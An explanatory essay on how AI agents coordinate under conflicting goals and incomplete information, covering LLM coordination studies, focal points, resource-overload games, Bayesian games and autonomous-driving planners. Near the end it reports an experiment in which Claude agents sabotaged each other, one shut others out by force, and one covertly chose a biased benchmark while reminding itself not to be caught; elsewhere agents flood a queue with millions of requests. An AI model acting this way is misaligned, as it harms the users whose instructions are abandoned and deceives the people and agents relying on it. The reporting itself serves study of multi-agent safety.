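Some everyday conflicts are easier because the situation suggests an answer. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents that had picked the same goal each decided separately how to resolve the conflict. Five of the seven models resolved over 90% of these conflicts at the first attempt, while the other two, both Llama models, resolved 71% and 61%. For every model, the team finished sooner on average than under a fixed rule favouring the lowest-numbered agent.

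The newest results are much stronger. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, with tools to run and revise it. The models could test a program only against itself, but were told to make it work with programs that other agents had written independently. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt.

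In six kitchens of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, programs from separate runs of GPT-6 Astra averaged between 137 and 211 points when they played together. The best of four older training methods, including Other-Play, scored between 6 and 112. In a version of Yokai that requires players to remember cards, separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.9 when they played together, compared with 5.7 for pairs of humans.

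In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also paired the agents with bots trained on games between humans and with a bot that follows conventions popular with human players.

| Method | With itself | With a separate run | With human-trained bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with high randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
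| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The second row shows that agents can score well in cross-play and still play badly with outsiders. Agents trained with high randomness play almost perfectly with one another, but they do worse than plain self-play agents with the human-trained bots and score under 5 with the convention bot. Their training method guarantees compatibility only with agents that also use it. Claude Fable 5.1 is a weaker Hanabi player but a much better partner for outsiders. Given a written description of the convention bot's conventions, it scored 20.25 with the bot, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself.

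The models that wrote the programs weren't complete strangers, since they were all trained on much of the same text. But memory of the games is unlikely to explain all of the results, because GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens and the models also did well in two new ones. Weaker models scored lower.

The instructions mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise the score of a program playing with itself, the more capable models produced a larger gap between scores with familiar partners and scores with strangers. These models are better at both building and avoiding private conventions. All these games are also fully cooperative, so neither agent has a reason to insist on its own favourite, unlike A and B with the early slot.

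### When agents have to differ

Shared habits can replace an agreed strategy. Thomas Schelling observed that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whatever option stands out to both of them, which is now called a focal point. If two people win a prize for making the same choice between heads and tails, most pick heads. But when A and B have jobs that are alike, they need to choose different slots, and a focal point leads them both to the same one.

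*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks by giving 301 people and 16 language models 12 open questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and the rest for giving a different one. The measure was the agreement rate, the probability that two separate answers are the same.

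| Pair | No incentive | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, average over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models adapted their answers to the task. Asked for any positive number, they said 1 only 6% of the time, but they said it 79% of the time when they had to match a partner. They also adjusted in the right direction when they had to differ, and their written reasoning often mentioned the need for an obscure answer, but two copies would then reason their way to the same one. At the extreme, copies of Gemma 3 27B still agreed 93% of the time when rewarded for differing, while copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time.

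If one agent gives answer r with probability p(r) and the other with probability q(r), they agree with probability Σ p(r)q(r). For copies that see the same prompt, p and q are identical, and the probability of agreement is lowest when they choose evenly among the answers. With n possible answers, copies therefore differ at most (n − 1)/n of the time, which is 96% for letters of the alphabet but only 50% for two slots. If A and B were copies with nothing to tell them apart, their joint payoff in a tie could average at most 2.5 out of 5.

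The models also fell well short of this limit on questions with many possible answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time, so a lack of ideas wasn't the obstacle. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, reduced unwanted agreement but also made them worse at matching. Telling them their partner was an exact copy changed agreement by only about two percentage points. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may randomise better.

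Newer models still converge when nobody tells them to differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all built on one model, that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen created a branch of the shared code with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Anthropic expects less uniformity outside the lab, where agents will have different histories and won't all be the same model.

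### Copies that know they are copies

If an agent knows that its partner will reason exactly as it does, it can predict the partner's choice by examining its own reasoning. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested how well 13 models coordinate this way. Each model played against another instance of itself. Both instances were told this, saw a table of payoffs and chose an action once, without communicating. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like coordination.

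Their score compares the joint payoff a with three reference points: the best possible joint payoff O, the worst possible W, and N, the joint payoff of the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. The score is

- (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and
- (a − N)/(N − W) if a is below N.

So a score of 1 is the best possible result, 0 matches that equilibrium, and −1 is the worst. With two urgent jobs in the two-slot example, O is 5 and W is 0. N is 1.6, from the equilibrium described earlier in which each agent goes early 80% of the time. Agents that always clash score −1. Agents that toss fair coins average 2.5 and score (2.5 − 1.6)/(5 − 1.6), or about 0.26.

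The two frontier models did well. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of the types, and about 0.5 or 0.6 in the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes and a game about contributing to a shared good.

The other 11 models were small open-weight models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Many did fairly well when both players had to do the same thing. In stag hunt and the contribution game, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9. But when the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result. They would have scored much higher by choosing at random. Size didn't predict success among these models.

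Copies with identical information can't reliably choose different actions, so for GPT-5.6 Luna to score highly in the same game, something must have distinguished its two instances. The difference was most likely that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2, which is enough for a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option". A and B's tie-break likewise depends on names that both agents interpret the same way.

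The small models did worse in larger groups. Sinishaw and colleagues also had them play in two teams, with four to six agents in all. When each agent had three actions to choose from, nearly every model scored below 0 in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the frontier models out of these games because of the cost.

### Too many agents at the bar

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a problem based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Everyone decides independently whether to go. If they all use the same method to forecast attendance, the forecast will be wrong, because everyone will go when it predicts an empty bar.

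Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, put language models in this position. Three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a resource that could serve only one or two of them. An agent earned 1 point for requesting when there was enough for everyone who asked, or for holding back when there wasn't, and lost 1 point otherwise. Each agent knew the number of agents and the capacity, and saw total demand in the last five to ten rounds. Most had a personality prompt, such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". The 43 runs lasted from 30 to 100 rounds.

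For comparison, Mori and Johnson calculated what would happen if each of N agents ignored the history and requested a unit with probability C/N, where C is the capacity. Average demand then equals capacity. With three agents and one unit, two or more agents request it in 7 out of 27 rounds on average, an overload rate of 25.9%. With four agents and two units, each agent requests a unit with probability 1/2, and three or more do so in 5 out of 16 rounds on average, or 31.25%.

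In the four-agent game, the smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds. The larger ones (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

This is weak evidence that larger models are worse. The runs differed in several ways, including the mix of personalities and the method of adding randomness. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error for the two figures, and all of the models are now old. Personality alone made a large difference. In the game with three agents and one unit, using only larger models, three risk-averse agents overloaded the resource in 25% of rounds, three contrarians in 70%, three trend-followers in 81% and three optimists in 89%.

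The coin-flip baseline is also demanding, because coin-flipping serves the system as a whole, while each agent was told to maximise its own points. In a single round of the four-agent game, when all four agents use the same equilibrium strategy, each requests about 65% of the time and the resource overloads about 57% of the time. By that standard, the smaller models did roughly what self-interested players would do, and only the larger ones did worse than that.

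Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to agents that reason alike and therefore act together. The mathematics behind this is sound. If each of N agents requests with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

When four agents toss separate fair coins, ρ is 0 and the variance is 1. If all four acted on the same toss, ρ would be 1 and the variance would be 4. Average demand would still be two units, but either everyone or no one would ask, and overloads would rise from 31.25% of rounds to 50%.

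However, correlation can't fully explain the overloads. An overload in this game takes at least three requests, so if demand averages two units, overloads can occur in at most two-thirds of rounds. The larger models exceeded that limit, so their demand must have averaged more than two units. Four independent agents that each requested 74% of the time would produce the same 72.5% overload rate. In the runs with a single personality, the measured correlations between agents were also close to zero. The agents were more alike in how often they made requests than in when they made them. Either similarity overloads a shared resource, but making the agents' choices independent would fix only the similarity in timing.

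Anthropic saw an extreme version when its agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. The agents set up background programs that tried the queue 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

Using a mixture of models can reduce collisions, as it did for pairs of agents in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, finds that the benefit depends on how scarce the resource is. Johnson simulated seven agents competing for between one and six units, using very small and old language models such as GPT-2 to forecast demand. When there was enough for fewer than about half the agents, a mixture of models caused fewer overloads than identical agents that learned from experience, but more than agents that each flipped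 a coin. When there was enough for more than about 60% of them, mixed agents that also learned had almost no overloads.

Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric vehicles and two charging points should give them all identical, cheap software. But the identical agents that did best under scarcity each made their own random choice, at a rate matched to the capacity. If all seven vehicles ran a program that reached the same decision, they would either leave both chargers empty or all arrive together.

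## When agents are wrong about each other's requirements

Suppose A and B now share a rule that the urgent job goes first and A's job goes first in a tie. But the machine no longer shows both jobs, so each agent sees only its own and assumes the other's is flexible, which is true half the time.

| A's job | B's job | A's slot | B's slot | A expects | B expects | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
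| Urgent | Urgent | Early | Early | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Urgent | Flexible | Early | Late | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Flexible | Urgent | Early | Early | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flexible | Flexible | Early | Late | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | | | | 3.5 | 3 | 1.75 | 1 |

When both jobs are urgent, each agent thinks only its own job is urgent, so both go early and clash. When only A's job is urgent, A goes early and B, expecting a tie, goes late. When only B's job is urgent, A expects a tie and B expects to have priority, so both go early and clash again. When both jobs are flexible, both assumptions are true and the rule works as intended.

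Together the agents expect 6.5 on average but get 2.75, half of the 5.5 they would get if they knew both jobs. An average of 6.5 is impossible, because the best joint payoff in any of the four cases is 6. In the first row they expect a total of 8, which would require two early slots. Each agent's own forecast is still consistent, since A, for example, expects 4 for itself and 2 for B. Only someone who saw both forecasts would notice that they can't both come true.

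A false belief does harm only if it changes what an agent does. In the second row, B is wrong about A's job but would go late anyway. The joint payoff would average 4 if B saw both jobs and only A made the false assumption, and 4.25 if only B made it.

Cautiously assuming that the other agent's job is urgent is no safer here. If both agents assumed this, they would clash in the late slot whenever A's job was flexible, and the joint payoff would again average 2.75.

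### The gap between forecast and result

Ferguson and colleagues, whose model of conjectured games came up earlier, measure this kind of disappointment with what they call the game-to-real gap. Let u⁽ⁱ⁾ be the combination of actions that player i predicts, and let u° be the combination that the players actually produce between them. If J_i is player i's cost, its gap is

J_i(u°) − J_i(u⁽ⁱ⁾),

the realized cost minus the predicted cost. A positive gap means that the player did worse than it expected. Counting a payoff as a negative cost, A's average gap in the two-slot example is 3.5 − 1.75 = 1.75, and B's is 3 − 1 = 2.

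The gap is the difference between an agent's result and its forecast, not between its result and the best one available. The two gaps add up to 3.75, but the agents' ignorance lowered their combined result by only 2.75. A pessimistic agent could do badly and still have no gap, because it expected a bad result.

Ferguson and colleagues study the gap in network games, where each player chooses how much of something to do, such as how much a firm invests. If each action is a single number, player i's cost is

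J_i(u) = ½u_i² − u_i(Σ_j P_ij u_j + ε_i).

The larger a player's action, the more the first term adds to its cost. The weight P_ij is how much player j's action adds to the value of player i's action, and ε_i, which the paper calls a shock, is an outside influence on player i, such as demand for a firm's product. Because the shock is part of a player's cost, anyone who misjudges it is wrong about that player's requirements.

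Player i's cost is lowest when u_i = Σ_j P_ij u_j + ε_i. Solving these equations for all the players at once gives the Nash equilibrium,

u = (I − P)⁻¹ε,

where I is the identity matrix. The equilibrium is unique as long as the interactions aren't too strong.

According to two propositions, such forecasts can miss by arbitrarily large amounts even when the players disagree only slightly. The first concerns beliefs about the shocks. For any limit on disagreement, however small, and any number M, however large, there is a network game in which no two players' beliefs about the shocks differ by more than the limit, but every player's gap is larger than M. The second is the same result for disagreements about the interaction weights.

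### How a small error grows

Two players are enough to see the mechanism. Let each affect the other with weight p, and let both true shocks be 1. The equilibrium actions are

u₁ = (ε₁ + pε₂)/(1 − p²) and u₂ = (ε₂ + pε₁)/(1 − p²).

Player 1 knows both shocks. Player 2 knows its own but believes that player 1's is 0.9.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's action | 2 | 10 |
| Player 2's action, as player 1 predicts it | 2 | 10 |
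| Player 2's actual action | 1.93 | 9.53 |
| Player 1's predicted cost | −2 | −50 |
| Player 1's actual cost | −1.93 | −45.74 |
| Player 1's gap | 0.07 | 4.26 |

A negative cost is a gain. The error is the same size in both columns, but player 1's gap is 64 times larger in the second.

Part of the reason is that the error echoes. Player 2 expects a little less from player 1 than it should, so it lowers its own action by 0.1p. It then expects player 1 to respond to that cut with another cut, lowers its own action again to match, and so on. Player 1 makes none of these cuts, but player 2 plans for all of them. They add up to

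0.1p(1 + p² + p⁴ + …) = 0.1p/(1 − p²),

which is 0.07 when p is 0.5 and 0.47 when p is 0.9. Player 1 also depends more on player 2 when the interaction is strong. Each unit missing from player 2's action costs player 1 p times its own action, or 1 in the first column and 9 in the second. So the shortfall is about seven times as large and each unit of it hurts nine times as much.

The player who makes the mistake loses little from it. When p is 0.9, player 2's cost is −49.89, compared with −50 if it had known the truth, so it loses 0.11 while player 1 loses 4.26. Player 2's action is close to its best one, and small deviations from the best action barely change its cost, but player 1 was counting on the full amount. Player 2 does better than it predicted because it expected too little from player 1, so its own gap is −4.51. An agent in this position has no unpleasant surprise to learn from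 and little to gain by getting better information, even though its partner would gain a lot.

The gap can be "arbitrarily large" in absolute terms, but strong interactions also raise what the players expect to gain. As a share of player 1's predicted gain, the gap is 3.3% in the first column and 8.5% in the second, and it stays below 10% however close p gets to 1. In the proof of the first proposition, the predicted gain grows faster than the gap as the interaction strengthens. In the proof of the second, Ferguson and colleagues get a large gap by scaling up the shocks, which increases the predicted gain in proportion. The propositions are therefore most worrying where an absolute amount matters, such as a fixed budget or the space between two cars.

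Ferguson and colleagues found that in randomly generated networks, larger disagreements led some players to do much worse than predicted and others to do better. As disagreements grew, the typical player became slightly more likely to beat its own forecast when players disagreed only about the strength of the interactions, but less likely when they also disagreed about the shocks.

### Which errors matter most

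Ferguson and colleagues show that when an agent can check only a few of its beliefs about others, starting with the agents highest in Bonacich centrality can be the wrong choice. Economists use this measure for how well connected an agent is in a network, counting indirect links as well as direct ones.

For players who disagree about shocks, they derive the gap exactly. Write L for (I − P)⁻¹, so that L_jk is how much player j's action rises when player k's shock rises by 1, echoes included. With single-number actions, player i's gap comes to

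Σ_{j≠i} u_i P_ij Σ_k L_jk(ε_k⁽ⁱ⁾ − ε_k⁽ʲ⁾),

where ε_k⁽ⁱ⁾ is what player i believes about player k's shock and u_i is the action player i chooses. A disagreement about player k therefore costs player i most when k has a strong effect on the players that i itself depends on. The paper's new centrality measures capture this overlap for each pair of players, where the standard measure gives one score per player.

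In an example with ten players, player 4 believes that one other player's shock is 2 when it is really 1. Player 4's gap is 3.78 if the mistake is about player 3 but only 3.11 if it is about player 5, even though player 5 has the highest centrality (5.00, compared with 3.75 for player 3). The formula also shows that two players can be right about each other and still suffer because they disagree about a third.

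All of this applies to agents that plan once and then have little chance to revise. Ferguson and colleagues have in mind cases such as an autonomous race car whose overtaking plan has to be ready before race day. Agents that keep re-planning can react to what the others do. Earlier proofs that such agents settle into steady behaviour assumed that they all solve the same game. *Stability Despite Misalignment* argues that they can settle even when they solve different games, at least if they know exactly how their actions affect the system and are wrong only about each other's objectives. The behaviour they settle into may still be poor for the group.

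### Mistakes about other drivers

Agents can be wrong about what other agents might do as well as what they want. In hypergame theory, which *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (2025) reviews, each player has its own version of the game, with its own list of players, available actions and rankings of outcomes. The theory uses rankings because exact payoffs are often hard to assign. Bennett and Dando applied it in 1979 to the fall of France in 1940, when French commanders had largely discounted a main attack through the Ardennes. A strategic surprise, in the theory's terms, is a result that a player did not foresee because its version of the game was wrong.

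An automated car merging into traffic, for example, may plan on the driver behind making room when that driver would never slow down. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of how automated vehicles prepare for unexpected events, describes planners based on game theory as highly sensitive to the costs they assume for other road users.

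In an early direct test, *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulated an automated car joining a two-lane road from a ramp. One other car was already in the target lane, and a second was trying to enter it from the other side. All three started at 7 metres per second. The other drivers were either aggressive, choosing speeds from 7 to 12 metres per second, or conservative, choosing speeds from 0 to 6. In a second test, the automated car turned left across an intersection without traffic lights, again with two other cars.

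The researchers compared two planners. The first assumed complete information. It gave every driver the full range of speeds, computed a single equilibrium and assumed everyone would follow it. The second allowed for different kinds of driver.

| Test | Planner | Collisions | Average closest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp merge | Assumes complete information | 4 of 8 runs | 0.33 m |
| Ramp merge | Allows for kinds of driver | 0 of 8 runs | 0.72 m |
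| Left turn | Assumes complete information | 15 of 40 runs | 0.55 m |
| Left turn | Allows for kinds of driver | 0 of 40 runs | 1.07 m |

In one of the ramp collisions, the car behind started 2 metres back at the same speed, so in a typical equilibrium the automated car would merge in front of it. The driver behind was aggressive and meant to accelerate, but the automated car still merged as that equilibrium prescribed, and they collided. The complete-information planner also gave the smoother ride in the ramp test, with gentler acceleration, because it ignored what the other drivers were trying to do.

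Eight runs are very few, so the left-turn result is stronger evidence. The set-up also favoured the better planner, because the simulated drivers came from the same list of types that it considered and played the same kind of game. That planner updated its estimates as the other drivers moved, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of accounting for uncertainty from the benefit of observing.

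*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a larger test from some of the same researchers, suggests a more modest difference. It compared a car that planned for the other drivers' single most likely intention with one that assigned probabilities to several possible intentions, in 500 simulations each of a merge and an intersection. Neither car updated its estimates, and the other cars knew everyone's intentions, so only the test car could be wrong. The car with a single guess came closer to the others, with a closest distance that averaged 2.12 metres in the merge and 2.39 at the intersection, compared with 2.35 and 2.83 for the car that considered several intentions.

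These averages don't show the worst cases. In two of the examples, the most likely intention had a probability of only 51%, but the single-guess car planned as though that intention were certain. When its guess was wrong in the merge, the car sped up and then had to brake hard. At the intersection, it tried to pass in front of two cars that it expected to yield, and crashed. The paper gives no overall collision rate, so it isn't clear how often it crashed.

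*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes another ramp test, in which an approaching car might or might not yield. The paper's planner tried to infer what the other car would do and had no collisions in 20 runs, while two other planners had two and five. The planner with two collisions was also the slowest, taking an average of 11.5 seconds to merge compared with 8.3 for the paper's planner, so driving more slowly did not make up for misreading the other car. Inference can also fail when it rests on a wrong assumption. *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games* (Soltanian and Zhang, 2025) found collisions at a simulated intersection when each car wrongly assumed that the other already knew its aims.

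### Conflicting instructions that look like hostility

Language-model agents can make the more basic mistake of misjudging why another agent is in the way. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. It started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own computer, and told each to convert a program on a shared fourth computer from Python to another language. Each copy had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

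Each agent's work kept disappearing because other agents had been given equally legitimate instructions that happened to conflict with its own. But every model Anthropic tested soon concluded that someone was obstructing it on purpose. The agents began to sabotage each other's work while protecting their own, and they grew more aggressive as the episodes went on. Each act of self-defence gave the others further evidence of an attack, so believing that others were hostile helped to make them hostile. This can't happen with A and B, whose jobs stay flexible or urgent whatever anyone thinks.

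Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- Force, where one agent shut the others out.
- Passivity, where all but one agent gave up and refused to take part.
- Truce, where all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- Unsettled, where the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Outcomes varied widely by model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with the earlier models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each of these two models left dozens of episodes unresolved.

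In many of the successful episodes, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They left each other messages, apologized, removed the interference they had set up, and asked a human to step in. Anthropic blames the worst escalation, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on a repeated failure to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

The high truce rate makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force, then later undid what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

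Unlike in the case of A and B, a correct belief would not have removed the conflict, because the program could end up in only one language and at least two of the three instructions had to fail. But an agent that knew its colleagues had contradictory orders would have had a reason to stop and ask whoever gave them, instead of defending itself against what looked like an attack. Anthropic reports no comparison in which the agents knew about each other from the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fighting came from ignorance and how much from the agents' determination to finish the task.

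Knowing what the others wanted didn't make the agents impartial, either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it warned itself not to be caught doing this. Rust won, and the two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

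## Planning with uncertainty about others' requirements

An agent that can't see another's requirements can give each possibility a probability and choose the action that does best on average, instead of treating one guess as true. But the other agent is doing the same, so under incomplete information each has to form beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on without end. This gets harder with more agents, because each of n agents has to form expectations about n − 1 others, and then (n − 1)² expectations about expectations.

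### Harsanyi's method

Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding an imaginary lottery at the start of the game that draws every player's type. Each player sees only its own type, but the odds of the lottery are common knowledge. A player who doesn't know another's payoffs is then a player who hasn't seen the result of an earlier chance move, as in poker, and game theorists already knew how to analyse such games.

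In Harsanyi's price war, the lottery determines each firm's costs and finances, and how much each firm learns about its rival. A firm that has seen its own draws can use the lottery's probability distribution to calculate the probability of everything else, including what the rival probably believes about it, without working through the endless list of expectations.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the modern definition. A Bayesian game consists of the agents, their actions, a set of possible types for each agent, a probability distribution p over combinations of types, and payoffs u_i(a, θ) that depend on the actions a and the types θ. The distribution p is the common prior. A strategy s_i specifies what agent i does for each type it might have. The strategies form a Bayesian equilibrium if, for every agent i and every type θ_i, the chosen action a_i maximises

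Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, s₋ᵢ(θ₋ᵢ), θ),

where −i stands for all the other agents and the sum runs over the types they might have. This is the Nash test applied to each type separately, using average payoffs.

### Solving the two-slot example

In the two-slot example, both agents know that the lottery makes each job urgent or flexible with equal probability. Let q be the probability that the other agent goes early, averaged over the jobs it might have.

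| Agent's own job | Expected payoff from going early | Expected payoff from going late | Early is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 4(1 − q) | q | q < 0.8 |
| Flexible | 3(1 − q) | 2q | q < 0.6 |

Suppose both agents use the same strategy. If q were below 0.6, every job would go early, making q equal to 1. If q were above 0.6, every flexible job would go late, making q at most 0.5. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 0.6. Urgent jobs then always go early, and a flexible job is worth 1.2 in either slot (3 × 0.4 early, 2 × 0.6 late).

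Urgent jobs are half of all jobs, so they account for 0.5 of q. Flexible jobs have to supply the other 0.1, which they do by going early with probability 0.2:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

An agent with a flexible job has no reason to prefer 0.2 to any other rate, since both slots are worth the same to it. But a different rate would give the other agent a reason to change its behavior.

An urgent job has an expected payoff of 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and a flexible one 1.2, so each agent averages 1.4. The joint payoff averages 2.8, compared with 5.5 when both agents know both jobs. The agents clash 52% of the time. Two urgent jobs always clash, two flexible jobs clash 68% of the time, and an urgent job and a flexible one clash 20% of the time.

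The result is barely better than the 2.75 that A and B got when each wrongly assumed that the other's job was flexible. The agents do now get the result they expect. They know how often they will clash, but they can't do anything about it on their own.

Not knowing each other's jobs accounts for less than half of the agents' loss. If they could see both jobs and put the urgent one first, but had no tie-break and played the symmetric equilibrium when the jobs were alike, their joint payoff would average 4. So 1.5 of the 2.7 points they lose come from having no tie-break, and the other 1.2 from not knowing each other's jobs.

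The game also has two lopsided equilibria, in which one agent always goes early and the other always late. Each is worth 5 on average. To reach one, the agents must already agree on who goes first, which Harsanyi's method doesn't determine.

### Where the probabilities come from

With this method, agents need to know only how likely the others' possible requirements are, not which ones they actually have. It still assumes that every agent has the right list of types, knows the payoffs of each type, uses the same prior and picks the same equilibrium.

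The shared prior is a strong assumption because it rules out agents with different models of the world. It also makes purely speculative trade impossible, as *Data as Commodity* (2025) explains, because anyone offered a bet would ask why the other side wanted it. That paper, which is about pricing data, drops the assumption because the buyers and sellers it models don't realise that others may be better informed. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III*, Harsanyi (1968) calls a game consistent if a single distribution can account for everyone's beliefs, and inconsistent otherwise.

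For agents that learn, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* equates the common prior with the distribution of training tasks. An agent that has mostly trained with urgent partners will behave as if urgent partners are common. Two developers with different training data will therefore tend to produce agents with different priors, even if neither writes down a probability.

In the two-slot example, disagreement about how many jobs are urgent hardly matters. Suppose A's developer thinks 20% of jobs are urgent, B's developer thinks 70% are, and the true share is still 50%. Each agent solves for the symmetric equilibrium using its own developer's figure. A then sends flexible jobs early half the time, and B always sends them late. Their joint payoff averages 2.875, slightly more than with the correct shared prior, because the disagreement happens to make A send flexible jobs early more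 often and B less often.

Threats are more dangerous. Suppose one agent threatens another, and the target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out. The target doesn't know whether the threatener has really committed itself, so it should give in only if it thinks the chance of commitment is above 20%. The threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 30%, expects it to give in, and makes the commitment. The target actually puts the chance at 10% and refuses. The threatener then carries out a threat it made only because it expected the target to give in. If the threatener had also used 10%, it would have foreseen the refusal and had no reason to commit.

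Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI, calls this the prior selection problem. There are many reasonable priors about what other agents want, and separate developers may give their agents different ones. Clifton pairs it with the equilibrium selection problem, in which each agent plays its part in a different good equilibrium. A and B had the second problem when each one's software broke ties in its own favor.

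### Whether smarter agents would solve this

Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that greater intelligence would not be enough to solve these two problems. Torges claims that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could have failed to reach a deal in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Reasoning can rule out foolish priors and bad agreements, but several reasonable ones remain, and each favours a different side. For example, one agent may want the agreement with the highest total payoff while another wants the most equal one.

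Agents could bargain over which prior or standard of fairness to use, but that choice also has winners and losers, so they would face the same kind of bargaining problem again. Bargaining over how to settle that problem would only lead to another. Torges calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". Training may also have fixed an agent's priors or its idea of fairness before it meets other agents.

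The argument shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but intelligence may still help. Torges accepts that advanced agents might reason their way to a standard they all find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training will favour agents that do this. The best evidence so far that capability helps comes from Chirra and colleagues, who had models write programs to play with unfamiliar partners. That evidence covers only games in which all players want the same outcome.

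Developers could instead agree in advance, and Torges thinks they are better placed to do so than their agents will be. Developers know less about which arrangement would favour them, so they have less reason to dispute the terms, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster is clear to all. They probably couldn't set priors directly in a neural network, where priors exist only implicitly, but they could agree on training environments and rewards, or share a module that handles bargaining. They could also build one joint system, which would remove the bargaining between agents.

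If one developer moves first and the others can see its choice, they have a strong incentive to match it. But in a close race, developers may all have to choose before seeing what the others chose. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for the arrangement it prefers.

### The electronic mail game

Two agents can have a common prior without each knowing what the other has seen. They can try to share this information by sending messages, but Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 that even a long exchange of confirmations can fail to produce coordination. The following version of his electronic mail game uses simpler payoffs.

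Agents C and D can each launch a joint job or wait. An agent that waits gets 0. On a good day, each gets 2 if both launch, but an agent that launches alone loses 3. On a bad day, any agent that launches loses 3. Half of all days are good, and only C can tell which. On a good day, C's computer automatically sends D a message. Each computer then confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, but each message has a one-in-ten chance of being lost. The exchange ends when a message is lost, and each agent sees how many messages its own computer has sent.

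1. On a bad day, C waits.
2. If D has received nothing, there is a 91% chance that the day is bad, so D waits.
3. Suppose C has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either the message was lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation was lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The first is more likely, at 0.1/0.19, or 53%. In that case D has received nothing and is waiting. Even if D would launch in the other case, launching is worth at most (0.09 × 2 − 0.1 × 3)/0.19, or about −0.63, to C, so C waits.
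4. Suppose D has received one message and its confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same calculation, there is a 53% chance that the confirmation never arrived, which leaves C in the position just described. D waits too.

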